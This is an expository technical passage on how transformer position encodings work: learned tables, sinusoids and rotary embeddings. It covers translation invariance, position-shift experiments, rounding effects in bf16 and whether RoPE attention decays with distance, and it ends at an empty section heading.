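The architecture doesn't force M to commute with shifts, but training data may lead it to do so. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for transformers with sinusoidal vectors and no feed-forward networks. The models learn tasks such as continuing "a b … a" with "b". Related tokens come in short blocks that each start at a random position, as if an unknown amount of unrelated text lay between the blocks.

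Training adjusts M using the gradient, which describes how the prediction error changes with each entry of M. If M already commutes with shifts and has no mixed terms, shifting every position leaves the scores, the predictions and the error unchanged. The shifted sequences are also exactly as likely as the originals, because the starting positions are random. The gradient averaged over all possible training sequences must therefore be the same before and after the shift, so its position part also commutes with shifts.

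A similar step removes the mixed terms, which link words to positions. Turning every clock hand by half a circle reverses the sign of all position vectors and leaves the word vectors unchanged. The mixed part of the average gradient must then equal its own negative, so it is zero. Each training step therefore adds a matrix of the permitted form, so a model that starts with that form keeps it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) used an earlier form of this symmetry argument.

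The permitted position matrices are combinations of "stay here", "go back one place", "go back two places" and so on, up to the length of a block. Symmetric data therefore favours translation invariance but not symmetry between before and after. Musat and colleagues trained a two-layer model with one head per layer and found that learning was concentrated in four directions. One was the previous-token pattern described above, in the first layer. Together with two others, it formed an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. The fourth stored memorised pairs of tokens. When the researchers confined the weights to these four directions after every training step, the model learned much as it did without the restriction.

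The proof covers only models that start with matrices of the permitted form. Experiments show that randomly initialised models move towards this form, but the proof does not establish it. The proof also assumes that word and position vectors occupy separate dimensions, which is not possible with the standard sinusoids, and that the matrices producing the values stay fixed. The random starting positions are also idealised, because they turn each clock hand independently, whereas moving a real text turns all the hands in step. The closest practical counterpart is the SHAPE experiment, where random shifts had a similar effect on a translation model that used ordinary sinusoids and learned all its matrices.

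## What do learned position embeddings learn?

Training sets every number in a learned position table separately, so the table has no built-in regularity like that of sinusoids. Trained tables still come close to translation invariance, as does much of the attention in the first layer. Whole models are not invariant, however, and many make worse predictions when their position numbers shift.

### One free vector per position

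BERT's position embedding table has 512 rows of 768 numbers, or 393,216 parameters, and the table in the smallest GPT-2 has 1,024 rows of the same width. Each model adds row i to the word vector at position i. The rows start random, and training adjusts them together with the other weights. The number of parameters grows in proportion to the maximum length, so Longformer, a model for long documents with 4,096 rows, needs eight times as many as BERT.

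Nothing in the architecture connects one row of the embedding table with the next. Swapping rows 7 and 300 would give an equally valid table, because the model uses position numbers only to look up rows. The dot product of two rows is always symmetric, but it may not be translation invariant or monotonic at all. In attention scores, the query and key matrices come between the two vectors, so symmetry is not guaranteed either.

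Training also updates each row only on texts long enough to reach it. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) describes the vectors beyond the training length as undefined. Rows within that length can also be poorly trained. BERT's developers used 128-token texts for the first 90% of training and 512-token texts for the rest. In the versions of BERT that distinguish capital letters, Wennberg and Henter found that the rows from 385 onwards looked almost untrained.

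### Regularities in trained tables

Wennberg and Henter computed the dot products between all pairs of position embeddings in BERT and three of its successors, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and ALBERT. All four of the resulting matrices had some Toeplitz structure, with similar values along each diagonal. Unrelated embeddings would produce no pattern off the main diagonal. The Toeplitz structure was much clearer in RoBERTa and ELECTRA than in BERT, where it was strongest among the first 128 positions.

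ALBERT's developers released a second version after longer training. A Toeplitz matrix explains more of the variation in version 2 than in version 1, and version 2 also performs better on average on language tasks. Longer training could have caused both changes, so this doesn't show that the regularity improved performance. Wang and colleagues also saw regularity develop as they trained a medium-sized BERT from random initialisation. The dot products at first showed no pattern but gradually became translation invariant and, over short distances, monotonic.

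A table can have this structure and still identify absolute positions. In *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, Wang and Chen (2020) fitted a linear regression to predict a position from its vector and tested it on held-out positions. They also trained a classifier to tell which of two vectors belongs to the later position.

| Position vectors | Average error in predicted position | Pairs in the wrong order |
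|---|---|---|
| BERT | 34.14 | 19.72% |
| RoBERTa | 6.06 | 7.23% |
| GPT-2 | 1.03 | 1.56% |
| Sinusoids | 0.0 | 5.08% |

The sinusoids are exactly translation invariant under the dot product, but the regression still recovers their positions perfectly because the slowest sine waves are almost straight lines over 512 positions.

Wang and Chen's conclusion that BERT and RoBERTa do not learn absolute positions is too strong. Always guessing the middle position would give an average error of 128, and the regression did much better than that even with BERT's embeddings, so they contain a good deal of information about position. The regression also had 768 inputs and only about 410 positions to learn from, so it could fit those positions perfectly and still predict the others badly.

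However, GPT-2's table is clearly more precise. Wang and Chen suggest that BERT and RoBERTa don't need such precise positions because they fill in missing words using text on both sides, so the nearest words are often enough. The amount of training may matter too. RoBERTa's developers raised the batch size, the number of examples per training step, from 256 to 8,192. When Wang and Chen trained a simplified RoBERTa with batches of 256, its table looked much like BERT's, but without the break at position 128.

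Learned relative vectors develop a similar bias toward short distances. Wang and colleagues trained a BERT model with a separate vector for each offset up to 64 positions in either direction. The vectors for small offsets were distinct, but those for offsets beyond about 20 to 25 positions were nearly identical.

### From the table to attention

In ALBERT, the query and key matrices mostly preserve this pattern, though they could have distorted it. Wennberg and Henter isolated the positional part of the attention scores in the twelve first-layer heads and found that it, too, was close to a Toeplitz matrix. Some heads favoured the previous or next token, some favoured several tokens on either side, and in others position had little effect.

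If the scores depend mainly on offset, a much smaller set of parameters might replace the table. Wennberg and Henter described the positional scores with a few bell-shaped curves per head, which took 2,160 parameters instead of ALBERT's 65,536. The model performed worse when these curves replaced the table, perhaps because the rest of the model had been trained with the table.

Wang and colleagues applied their repeated-word test to BERT models with different encodings. The table below shows the main results. A perfect score is 0 for the first five measures, and a direction balance above 1 means more attention on earlier tokens than on later ones.

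| Encoding | Translation invariance, all tokens | Translation invariance, without special tokens | Monotonicity, first 20 offsets | Monotonicity, all offsets | Symmetry | Direction balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned table | 0.503 | 0.014 | 0.021 | 0.246 | 0.0012 | 1.19 |
| Fixed sinusoids | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.019 | 0.194 | 0.0010 | 1.03 |
| Sinusoids with learned frequencies | 0.065 | 0.038 | 0.024 | 0.194 | 0.0004 | 1.03 |
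| Learned relative vectors | 0.118 | 0.0007 | 0.005 | 0.158 | 0.0007 | 1.19 |

Learned position embeddings have the worst translation-invariance score when all tokens are counted, but a very good one when BERT's special tokens are excluded. These are [CLS], which always comes first, and [SEP], which ends each segment. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to [CLS]. Learned embeddings can give position 1 a vector unlike any other, so that tokens attend to [CLS] in the same way from any distance. Sinusoidal encodings can't do this because one formula produces every vector. The learned embeddings therefore depart from translation invariance mostly where the training data do too, which may help on classification tasks, where BERT's answer depends on [CLS].

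Learned relative vectors also score worse when the special tokens are included, even though they encode position only as an offset. This is probably because the special tokens differ in content from the repeated word. A fixed first token can reveal absolute position even in a relative scheme. *Rotary Masked Autoencoders are Versatile Learners* (2025) shows that a bidirectional model with rotary encoding can recover a token's absolute position by comparing the token with a learned marker. Without the marker, the model's positional information is purely relative.

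Monotonicity holds only over short distances. With the learned table, about 2% of pairs are in the wrong order within the first 20 offsets, compared with 25% over all offsets.

The comparison between encodings is not entirely fair. Wang and colleagues started every model from the published BERT checkpoint, replaced its position encoding, and trained it for five passes over the data with 128-token sequences and two with 512-token sequences. The model with the learned table kept query and key matrices already trained with that table, while the sinusoidal model had to adapt the same matrices to new position vectors. Its error of 0.214 may reflect the short adaptation more than a weakness of sinusoids. A translation model trained with fixed sinusoids from the start had an error of 0.021 on the same measure, although it also differed from BERT in task and architecture.

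This problem affects the ranking of the encodings but not the finding that learned tables become regular. The tables of RoBERTa, ELECTRA and ALBERT came from separate training runs, and the medium-sized BERT started from random weights.

GPT-2 scored 0.111 for translation invariance without special tokens, well above BERT's 0.014. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the extra attention GPT-2 gives the first few tokens at any distance. The causal mask probably also contributes, because later tokens divide their attention among more predecessors.

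### Shifting the position numbers

The measurements so far cover the embedding table and the first layer. To test whole models, Sinha and colleagues applied their renumbering test to 67,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked whether the model assigned the grammatical one a higher probability. Accuracy dropped sharply in GPT-2, in Meta's OPT models and in BART, which combines an encoder with a decoder. RoBERTa was much more robust. Shifting the position numbers changed attention patterns in every layer of GPT-2 but had little effect on RoBERTa's.

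These results come from a relatively lenient version of the test. When Sinha and colleagues shifted every token, all the models did badly. Leaving the first special token in its usual place improved the results considerably, and adding an end-of-sentence marker before the text improved them further. Part of the drop in performance therefore came from moving a token that normally has a fixed position.

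Sinha and colleagues tested how changing the starting position affected OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters on six tasks, including commonsense reasoning and science questions. Without worked examples in the prompt, accuracy fell on most tasks as the starting position increased, and it tended to fall more for larger models. Five worked examples reduced the losses but did not remove them. The effect was also erratic. For example, the largest model did best on a paraphrase task when the position numbers were shifted by 300.

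A smaller experiment appears to give a more favourable result. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) shifted the position numbers of three short texts by up to 10. GPT-2's most probable next token stayed the same for moderate shifts, although its predictions were less stable than those of models with RoPE. One of the texts was "The capital of France is". Sinha and colleagues give the same example, but report that a medium-sized GPT-2 continues it with "Paris" at the normal positions and with "the" after a shift of 10.

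The two results are compatible. Sinha and colleagues' example also adds two special tokens, so the shift may not be the only cause of the change. The word "the" is also a possible continuation. Marro and colleagues tested only three texts and used a small part of GPT-2's 1,024 positions. The larger experiments, including the earlier test of twelve public models with learned tables, are stronger evidence.

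Models with nearly translation-invariant tables can fail this test partly because the measurements of first-layer attention use an average or repeated word. With real words, the mixed terms matter again, and the values carry position into higher layers.

The test is also unlike anything in training. GPT-2's training texts fill the whole context window, so a token at position 300 always has 299 tokens before it. After a shift, it may have only five. A model that uses the position number to judge how much text came before will then make mistakes, even if it handles the same sentence well in the middle of a real document. Sinha and colleagues suggest another explanation, that models would have to see words and sentences at every position to learn that only their relative positions matter, and natural text rarely provides this.

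Training on shifted sentences helped less than one might expect. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned models on three small classification tasks with position numbers shifted by 0, 100, 200 or 300. Performance dropped when the shift in testing differed from the one in training. Even when the two matched, models trained and tested with a shift did worse than those without one. A fixed shift trains the model at another set of positions, so it doesn't prevent the model from relying on a particular set as a random shift does.

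### An induction head tied to absolute positions

A model can be perfectly translation-invariant on all its training texts and still fail on longer ones. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves this with an induction head. The framework covers causal models with learned position embeddings that must solve a task wherever it starts in the context window.

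Suppose the table has 100 rows and the training texts contain at most 50 tokens, starting at any position where they fit. For the induction head to find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, each token must first record which token came just before it. Huang and colleagues construct two first-layer heads that do this correctly at different positions:

| Head | Positions where it copies the previous token | Positions where it copies the token two places back |
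|---|---|---|
| A | 1–75 | 76–100 |
| B | 26–100 | 1–25 |

The second layer uses head A's records when the current token is at position 75 or earlier, and head B's after that. Head A's records are all correct up to position 75. A token at position 80 uses head B's records, but in a text of 50 tokens it cannot attend to anything before position 31, so the faulty records at positions 1 to 25 don't affect it. The model therefore answers correctly for every training text at every starting position. In a text of 100 tokens, tokens that use head B's records can attend to the faulty ones, and the model makes mistakes.

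Huang and colleagues rule out such solutions by requiring translation invariance inside the model as well as in its answers. For any product M of the learned matrices that connects two position vectors, they require

pᵢᵀM pⱼ = pᵢ₊ₖᵀM pⱼ₊ₖ

for every shift k that stays within the table. Any term that contains only one position vector must be the same at all positions, which removes the dependence on absolute position in the mixed terms.

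One theorem assumes translation invariance and shows when a model that solves a task on shorter texts will also solve it on longer ones. It applies to tasks that a single algorithm can solve at every length, using position only through short offsets and repeating patterns such as odd and even. An idealised training procedure chooses one of the simplest models that solve the task on all texts up to half the length of the position table. Once the table is long enough, that model also solves the task on texts that fill the whole table. The theorem does not show that ordinary training produces translation invariance.

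### Do random starting positions cause the invariance?

Huang and colleagues conjecture that translation invariance emerges when the training task does not depend on where a text starts. They suspect that solutions like the two-headed one above are usually more complicated than translation-invariant ones, so training tends not to produce them. The proof by Musat and colleagues in the previous section supports a similar conclusion, but it requires the model to start in a symmetric state, whereas a learned table starts with random rows.

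Ordinary language data come close to meeting the condition. Grammar doesn't depend on absolute position, except at the beginning of a document. BERT's pairing and trimming of sentences also shifts text as a side effect. A given phrase is about as likely to start at position 200 as at 201, so the two positions' embedding rows have similar roles relative to their neighbours.

Trained models provide some support for the conjecture. Huang and colleagues examined five small transformers that had learned tasks such as sorting and copying from examples with random starting positions. For each head, they measured how much the positional part of the score varied between pairs of positions with the same offset. The variation was close to zero in most heads. It was far larger in one head of a copying model, but that head still gave about 80% of its attention to the previous token wherever the text started.

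GPT-2 was less regular. In some heads the positional scores were nearly constant, and so trivially translation invariant. In others they varied considerably, with high scores for nearby tokens and again for tokens about 300 places away. In the most variable head, attention still went mainly to nearby tokens at starting positions of 100 to 400, and the pattern differed only near the beginning of the window. These measurements are consistent with the conjecture, but they were not compared with measurements of models trained at fixed positions, so they cannot show that random starting positions were the cause.

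In the SHAPE experiment by Kiyono and colleagues, randomly shifting positions by up to 500 during training made the encoder's internal vectors almost independent of how positions were numbered, while the vectors of the same model trained without shifts changed with the numbering. The random shifts therefore caused the invariance in this case, although the model used sinusoidal rather than learned position vectors. With a learned table, the same method would need up to 500 additional rows, but it would also train each row on a wider variety of words.

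A more distant parallel comes from *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, in which Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to recognise three-dimensional shapes from sets of points. When the training data included shifted copies of each shape, the models learned to ignore shifts, including shifts larger than any in training. These models had no position encoding, and the shifts changed their input coordinates, so the result supports the general idea but not the specific claim about position tables.

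Random shifts added almost no training time, and their effect on translation quality depended on the data. With ordinary training data, the shifted and unshifted models had nearly the same BLEU scores, 30.49 and 30.46. When Kiyono and colleagues removed all training sentences longer than 50 tokens, random shifts raised the score from 29.22 to 29.80, close to the 29.86 of a model with Shaw's relative encoding. On inputs of ten joined sentences, the score rose from 38.23 to 39.09, and predictions improved most for rare words. A rare word occurs at only a few positions in the training data, and random shifts train the model on it at many more.

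## How does rotary encoding make attention depend on distance?

Models with sinusoidal vectors or learned tables can become nearly translation invariant through training. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) makes the attention scores translation invariant whatever the model's weights are, by rotating each query and key through an angle proportional to its token's position.

### Rotating queries and keys

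RoPE began as an attempt to combine the advantages of absolute and relative encodings. Su (2021), in *Transformer Upgrade Path*, a series of blog posts, observes that absolute encodings are simple and quick to compute, while relative encodings represent offsets directly and often work better. A month later, Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, presented the method to a wider audience. The goal is a function f that combines a vector with a position so that

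f(q, i) · f(k, j) depends only on q, k and j − i

Rotary encoding processes each query and key separately. EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings*, an explanation by the group that developed GPT-J, points out that such a method also works with faster approximations of attention that never compute the full table of scores, whereas T5's bias requires that table.

In two dimensions, a rotation is enough. Let R(φ) be the matrix with rows (cos φ, −sin φ) and (sin φ, cos φ), which turns a vector anticlockwise through the angle φ. RoPE multiplies the query at position i by R(ωi) and the key at position j by R(ωj), where the frequency ω is the angle per position. Their dot product is

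[R(ωi) q] · [R(ωj) k] = qᵀ R(ωi)ᵀ R(ωj) k = qᵀ R(ω(j − i)) k

The transpose of a rotation matrix is the reverse rotation. Rotating back by ωi and then forward by ωj is the same as rotating once by ω(j − i), so the attention score depends on the tokens' positions only through their difference. Rotation also preserves a vector's length, so the score cannot exceed the product of the query and key lengths, however far apart the tokens are.

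### A worked example

Suppose ω = 1 and every token has the same query, q = (1, 0), and the same key, k = (cos 1, sin 1). Before rotation, the key is 1 radian (about 57 degrees) anticlockwise from the query. At offset m = j − i, the angle between them is m + 1, so the score before dividing by √d is cos(m + 1).

| Offset m | −7 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.96 | −0.99 | −0.42 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.54 | −0.42 |

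The previous token gets the highest score. If the query is at position 5 and the key at position 4, the query rotates from 0 to 5 radians and the key from 1 to 5, so they point in the same direction and the score is 1. At positions 205 and 204, both end up at 205 radians and the score is again 1, as translation invariance requires.

The scores differ by direction, since the previous token scores 1 and the next token −0.42. They also don't fall steadily with distance. The token seven places back scores 0.96 because six more steps turn the key almost all the way round the circle. The token 45 places back scores 0.9998 because its key has made almost exactly seven extra turns. A single pair of dimensions therefore can't reliably distinguish the previous token from some tokens much farther back.

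### Where direction comes from

Multiplying out the rotation separates the score into two parts:

qᵀ R(ωm) k = (q₁k₁ + q₂k₂) cos(ωm) + (q₂k₁ − q₁k₂) sin(ωm)

As with sinusoidal vectors, only the sine part changes sign when the offset does, so the score depends on the offset's direction only through that part. In the example, the cosine and sine coefficients are 0.54 and −0.84. The cosine part is 0.29 at both offsets −1 and +1, while the sine part is 0.71 at −1 and −0.71 at +1, so the totals are 1 and −0.42.

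The size of the sine part depends on the angle from the query to the key before rotation, called the phase. With δ for this angle, the score is

|q| |k| cos(ωm + δ)

If the query and key point in the same direction, the phase δ is zero, the sine part vanishes, and the score is symmetric around the current token. A nonzero phase moves the score's peak to the offset −δ/ω. A phase of 1 radian puts the peak one place back when ω is 1, and ten places back when ω is 0.1.

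RoPE lets attention scores depend on direction, but the learned query and key matrices determine how much direction affects a head's attention. A head can prefer the previous token regardless of the words only if the phase is similar for most pairs of words. This can happen when all queries share a large common component and all keys do too. Direction is useful even under a causal mask, because the sine term can shift the peak score from the current token to an earlier one.

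### From one pair to a whole head

An attention head has many more than two dimensions, so RoPE divides them into pairs and rotates pair t at its own frequency ωₜ. The frequencies follow the sinusoidal formula, with d, the number of dimensions in one head, in place of D. In LLaMA-2-7B, each head has 128 dimensions and so 64 pairs. As with sinusoidal vectors, the small rotations lie along the diagonal of one large matrix, so the pairs never mix. The absolute positions therefore cancel in each pair as before, and the head's score is the sum of the pairs' scores.

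The software multiplies the numbers in each pair by the right sines and cosines instead of building this matrix. Li notes that some programs pair neighbouring dimensions while others pair the first half of the vector with the second half. Both work as long as the code and the model's weights use the same convention. When a model generates text, it can store each key after rotation and reuse it for every later token, because the rotation depends only on the key's own position. But the software must then number tokens consistently when it adds padding or reuses stored text, which Li says is where programmers most often make mistakes.

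Complex numbers give a more compact formula. Treat the two query dimensions in pair t as one complex number Qₜ, and the two key dimensions as Kₜ. A rotation through φ is then multiplication by e^(iφ), where i is now the imaginary unit and not a position. The score becomes

S(m) = Re Σₜ zₜ e^(imωₜ), where zₜ = conj(Qₜ) Kₜ / √d

Here conj reverses the sign of the imaginary part, and Re keeps only the real part of the sum. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) uses the same form with the opposite sign for distance. The content of the two tokens determines each zₜ, and the offset only rotates it.

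Since position multiplies content in this formula, moving two keys together to a different offset can reverse which one scores higher for a given query, which Wu and colleagues call semantic reversal. With the query (1, 0) from the example, a key pointing in the same direction scores 1 at offset 0 and 0.54 at offset −1, while a key turned by 1 radian scores 0.54 at offset 0 and 1 at offset −1. ALiBi and T5's bias can't cause such a reversal, because they add the same number to the scores of any two keys at the same offset.

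### Why training cannot remove the invariance

Because RoPE rotates the queries and keys after the model has applied its learned matrices, the score is

√d · sᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ R(j − i) (W_K xⱼ)

Here R(j − i) is the full rotation matrix for the offset. The score depends on position only through this offset, whatever values the two learned matrices take. If the model instead rotated the word vectors before applying the learned matrices, the score would be xᵢᵀ R(i)ᵀ M R(j) xⱼ, with M = W_QᵀW_K as before. That score would depend on position only through the offset, for all words, if M commuted with the rotations. Sinusoidal encoding needs the same condition, which training may not satisfy.

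The positional part of a sinusoidal model's attention score can also be a sum of sines and cosines of the offset. But its coefficients are the same for all words, whereas RoPE's depend on the query and key. A RoPE head can therefore attend more strongly to one word when it is nearby and to another when it is farther away.

RoPE acts in every layer, so each layer has direct access to the offsets. Sinusoidal vectors are added only before the first layer. RoPE doesn't rotate the values because, as Li explains, position should mainly affect which tokens a model attends to, not the content it collects from them. Position can still affect that content indirectly, by changing the attention weights.

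### Testing the guarantee

Marro and colleagues ran the same shift test on GPT-2 and on six models with RoPE: Llama 2, Llama 3, Phi-3, Gemma, Gemma 2 and Mistral. The shifts had a negligible effect on the next word the RoPE models predicted, but stretching or compressing the texts' positions, which changes the offsets, visibly altered the predictions.

The test is small, but larger ones gave the same result. Zhang and colleagues gave four RoPE models 512 sequences of 512 tokens and shifted the position numbers by up to 256. In 32-bit arithmetic, no attention score changed by more than 0.32% of the largest score. In 64-bit arithmetic, the largest change was about four parts in a trillion, so the differences were rounding errors. The shift changed at most 0.038% of the models' top predictions, all where the leading candidates were nearly tied, compared with 14% to 87% in four models with learned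 position tables.

Zhang and colleagues also trained small models to solve Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They shifted all the position numbers while a model was partway through writing out its search. The shift did not change the outcome of any of the 2,128 puzzles tested with a RoPE model, but it reduced the success rate of a model with absolute position embeddings from 53% to about 13%. The two models also differed in depth, so the encoding alone may not explain the size of the gap.

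These results mostly confirm that the software implements the mathematics correctly. They do not show that RoPE models ignore where a passage is. The passage's tokens still give some of their attention to any text placed before it, which changes their outputs and therefore the queries and keys that the next layer computes from them. RoPE also does not protect accuracy when offsets change. In Zhang and colleagues' test with a gap in the numbering, accuracy changed significantly in 63 of 64 combinations of RoPE model and gap size.

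### Rounding errors and the first token

The positions cancel completely only in exact arithmetic. Many models run in bf16, which keeps only two to three significant decimal digits. In the worked example, the rotated query and key are both (0.2837, −0.9589) at positions 5 and 4. Rounding these numbers to bf16 changes the score from 1 to 0.996. At positions 205 and 204, which have the same offset, the rounded vectors give 0.9999.

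In *When Precision Meets Position*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in LLaMA-2-7B. Their software computed the rotations in 32-bit precision, but the fast attention code required the rotated vectors in bf16. They ran 50 texts of 4,096 tokens with different position shifts and compared the attention weights. The attention weights changed in bf16 but not when the whole calculation used 32 bits. The changes were much smaller in a model with random parameters, so training had amplified them.

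Most of the difference came from attention to the first token. Without it, the other tokens largely kept their translation invariance. The discrepancy in the first token's scores also grew as the text lengthened from 64 to 8,192 tokens. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that the first token's position number acts as an absolute position. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. Trained models often give the first token a large share of their attention, and a measure that adds up changes in attention weights will register the most change where the weights are largest.

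To find out whether these errors affect performance, the researchers trained LLaMA-2-7B on long windows that each contained several documents, and blocked attention between documents. In one version they numbered the tokens continuously through the window, and in the other they restarted the numbering at each document. In exact arithmetic the two versions would be equivalent, because the offsets within each document are the same in both. They tested both on RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding facts and tracing variables in long texts.

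Restarting the numbering improved the RULER score in 14 of 17 comparisons across three training datasets and several text lengths. The average gain was 0.6 points and the largest was 2.5. Wang, Liu and colleagues call the improvement consistent, but it is small. RULER scores also fluctuate during training, although the researchers averaged them over five checkpoints. The evidence that bf16 changes attention is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it does serious harm.

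They also proposed AnchorAttention, in which all documents in a window share one first token with a fixed position. It scored between 0.3 and 4.4 points higher than restarting the numbering. This gain is larger, but the method also changes which tokens a document can attend to and how the rest of the window is numbered, so better numerical precision may not be the only cause.

When Zhang and colleagues later repeated their shift test in bf16, rounding had little effect on answers. They left out one small RoPE model that could hardly do the tasks even without a shift. The accuracy of the other 15 RoPE models stayed within 2.2 percentage points of its original value, and only two Qwen2.5 models showed statistically significant changes. Rounding may matter more at greater lengths, since these prompts had at most about 3,000 tokens, while Wang, Liu and colleagues trained on windows of up to 128,000.

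### Using the imaginary part

The complex formula keeps only the real part of a sum that also has an imaginary part. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real*, argue that discarding it loses information about position, and propose RoPE++, which uses it in additional attention heads. Computing the imaginary score takes only one extra step, turning the query a quarter-turn clockwise before the usual rotation. For one pair, the score becomes

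−|q| |k| sin(ωm + δ)

In the worked example, the imaginary score is 0 for the previous token, 0.84 for the token two places back and 0.91 for the token three places back. When the query and key point in the same direction, the score starts at zero for the current token and rises with distance before it falls. Its average over all frequencies declines very slowly at long distances, so the imaginary heads give distant text more weight than the ordinary heads.

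The claim about lost information needs some qualification, because an ordinary head can learn query weights that already include the quarter-turn and so produce the same scores as an imaginary head. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that imaginary heads with their own weights would be no different from standard RoPE. RoPE++ differs because each imaginary head shares its query, key and value weights with an ordinary head, so the same stored keys and values serve two patterns of attention.

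Sharing the weights may also help with texts longer than those in training. The slowest pairs turn so little during training that some query dimensions are multiplied only by positive sines and cosines. Longer texts produce negative values, which did not occur in training. The quarter-turn exposes the same weights to both signs during training. Liu and colleagues report that, as a result, prediction error rose more slowly beyond the supported length.

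RoPE++ was tested on models with 376 million and 776 million parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens and then further on longer texts. One version kept the stored keys and values at their usual size and doubled the number of heads. It beat standard RoPE on long-text tests of up to 64,000 tokens, but it required more computation and had a larger output matrix, which could explain part of the gain. The other version kept the number of heads the same and halved the stored data and the query, key and value weights. It performed about as well as standard RoPE on long texts and slightly better on average on short ones. This is better evidence for the method because the model had fewer parameters than the one it matched, though both model sizes tested are far smaller than leading language models.

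## Does rotary encoding make attention weaken with distance?

RoPE makes attention scores fall with distance only for certain queries and keys. It guarantees that position affects a score only through the offset between the two tokens, but not how the score changes with that offset. Su and colleagues claimed that RoPE also has "long-term decay", meaning that the dot product of a query and a key falls as their tokens move apart. They considered this desirable because distant words usually have less to do with each other. Many later papers repeat the claim as a general fact about RoPE.

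### The bound in the RoFormer paper

The argument starts from the complex form of the score, S(m) = Re Σₜ zₜ e^(imωₜ), in which zₜ depends on the content of the two tokens and the exponential on their offset m. Let Eₜ be the sum of the first t exponentials:

Eₜ(m) = e^(imω₀) + … + e^(imωₜ₋₁)

Each exponential is then a difference, Eₜ₊₁ − Eₜ. Summation by parts regroups the terms so that the differences fall on the content instead:

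Σₜ zₜ e^(imωₜ) = −Σₜ Eₜ₊₁ (zₜ₊₁ − zₜ)

Here the value of z after the last pair counts as zero. It follows that

|S(m)| ≤ max |zₜ₊₁ − zₜ| · Σₜ |Eₜ₊₁(m)|

The first factor depends only on content and the second only on the offset. At offset zero every exponential equals 1, so the sums Eₜ are as large as possible. At larger offsets the exponentials point in different directions and partly cancel. Su and colleagues plotted the average size of Eₜ, which falls with some ripples over the first 250 positions. This plot shows the upper bound, although *ID-Align* (Li and Zhang, 2025) describes it as the score for an all-ones query and key.

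The score can rise even while its upper bound falls, as long as it stays below the bound. This bound is also very loose. Suppose a head has 64 pairs of dimensions and zₜ is 1 in each. The score then cannot exceed 64 at any distance. At a distance of 250, the average size of Eₜ is still about 7 or 8, so the bound is around 500 and does not limit the score any further.

The bound limits only the size of the score, not its sign. If a score goes from −10 to −2 as two tokens move apart, its size falls but the attention weight grows. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, nevertheless describes cancellation between the rotations as "strictly driving the attention magnitude to decay".

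### When the query and key are aligned

The argument for decay is better when the query and key point in the same direction. If all their entries are equal, every pair of entries has the same zₜ, and the score is proportional to ψ(m). This is the same sum of cosines that gives the dot product of two sinusoidal position vectors. With 64 pairs and the standard frequencies, the score falls to 67% of its starting value at a distance of 10, 48% at 100 and 16% at 1,000.

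The decline is roughly logarithmic, because each tenfold increase in distance makes about another quarter of the pairs turn far enough to cancel out. *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning* (2026) derives this pattern for queries and keys with a fixed alignment. The share of the score that remains at distance n is approximately

1 − ln n / ln b

where b is the base of the frequencies, normally 10,000. At a distance of 1,000 this gives 25%, somewhat more than the exact sum. Llama 3 uses a base of 500,000, which raises the estimate to 47%. Developers have often justified larger bases on the ground that they slow the decay, and for aligned queries and keys they do.

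### Two arguments against a general decay

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, object that constant vectors are unrealistic. They instead draw the entries of the query and key independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. The expected score is then zero at every distance, because for independent vectors the expected value of qᵀR(m)k is the average query times R(m) times the average key, and both averages are zero. Under the same assumption, rotating the key doesn't change its distribution, so the whole distribution of scores, not only its average, is the same at every distance.

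Their second argument is a construction. For any query q and any offset r, there is a key that gives the highest score at exactly that offset:

k = R(−r) q

The score at offset m is then proportional to qᵀR(m − r)q, which is largest when m = r. If every pair of the query has the same length, the curve is ψ centred on r instead of on the current token. Suppose r is −100 and all tokens have this key. The token 100 places back gets the highest possible score, the tokens 90 and 110 places back get 67% of it, and the current token gets 48%. The score therefore roughly doubles between the current token and the token 100 places back.

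This shows that RoPE allows attention to peak at any distance, but not how often trained models do this. Barbero and colleagues did find heads in Google's Gemma 7B that attend to a fixed position, such as the previous token (see the next section).

### Which assumptions matter

Liu and colleagues, who proposed RoPE++, defend the claim of decay by saying it concerns average scores, whereas Barbero and colleagues discuss individual cases. But the argument from random vectors is also about an average, so this doesn't answer it. Liu and colleagues' formula for the expected score multiplies ψ(m) by μ² + σ², where μ is the mean of each entry and σ² its variance. The σ² term is correct only if the key is nearly a copy of the query. For independent vectors only μ² remains, and it is zero in Barbero and colleagues' example.

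Li and Zhang generalise that example by letting the average query μ_q and the average key μ_k differ from zero. The expected score becomes

μ_qᵀ R(m) μ_k

so the two averages behave like a single query and key. In simulations with 1,000 random draws for each choice of averages, the expected score fell with distance for some choices and rose for others. The simplest case of a rise is a pair of averages that point in opposite directions. Their score starts out negative and moves towards zero as the rotations spread them apart.

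| Assumption about the query and key | Expected score as distance grows |
|---|---|
| Same constant vector | Falls overall, with ripples |
| Independent, both with mean zero | Zero at every distance |
| Independent, with averages that point the same way | Falls overall |
| Independent, with averages that point in opposite directions | Rises overall |
| Key is the query plus random noise | Falls overall |

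The last row leads to a more useful version of the claim. *CoPE* (2026) compares a key that resembles the query with an unrelated key drawn from the same distribution. The similar key's expected advantage, before the division by √d, is

2σ² ψ(m)

which shrinks overall with distance, though not steadily. So under these assumptions RoPE makes it harder for a head to pick out matching content far away, even if the average score over unrelated keys doesn't change at all.

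### Measurements in trained models

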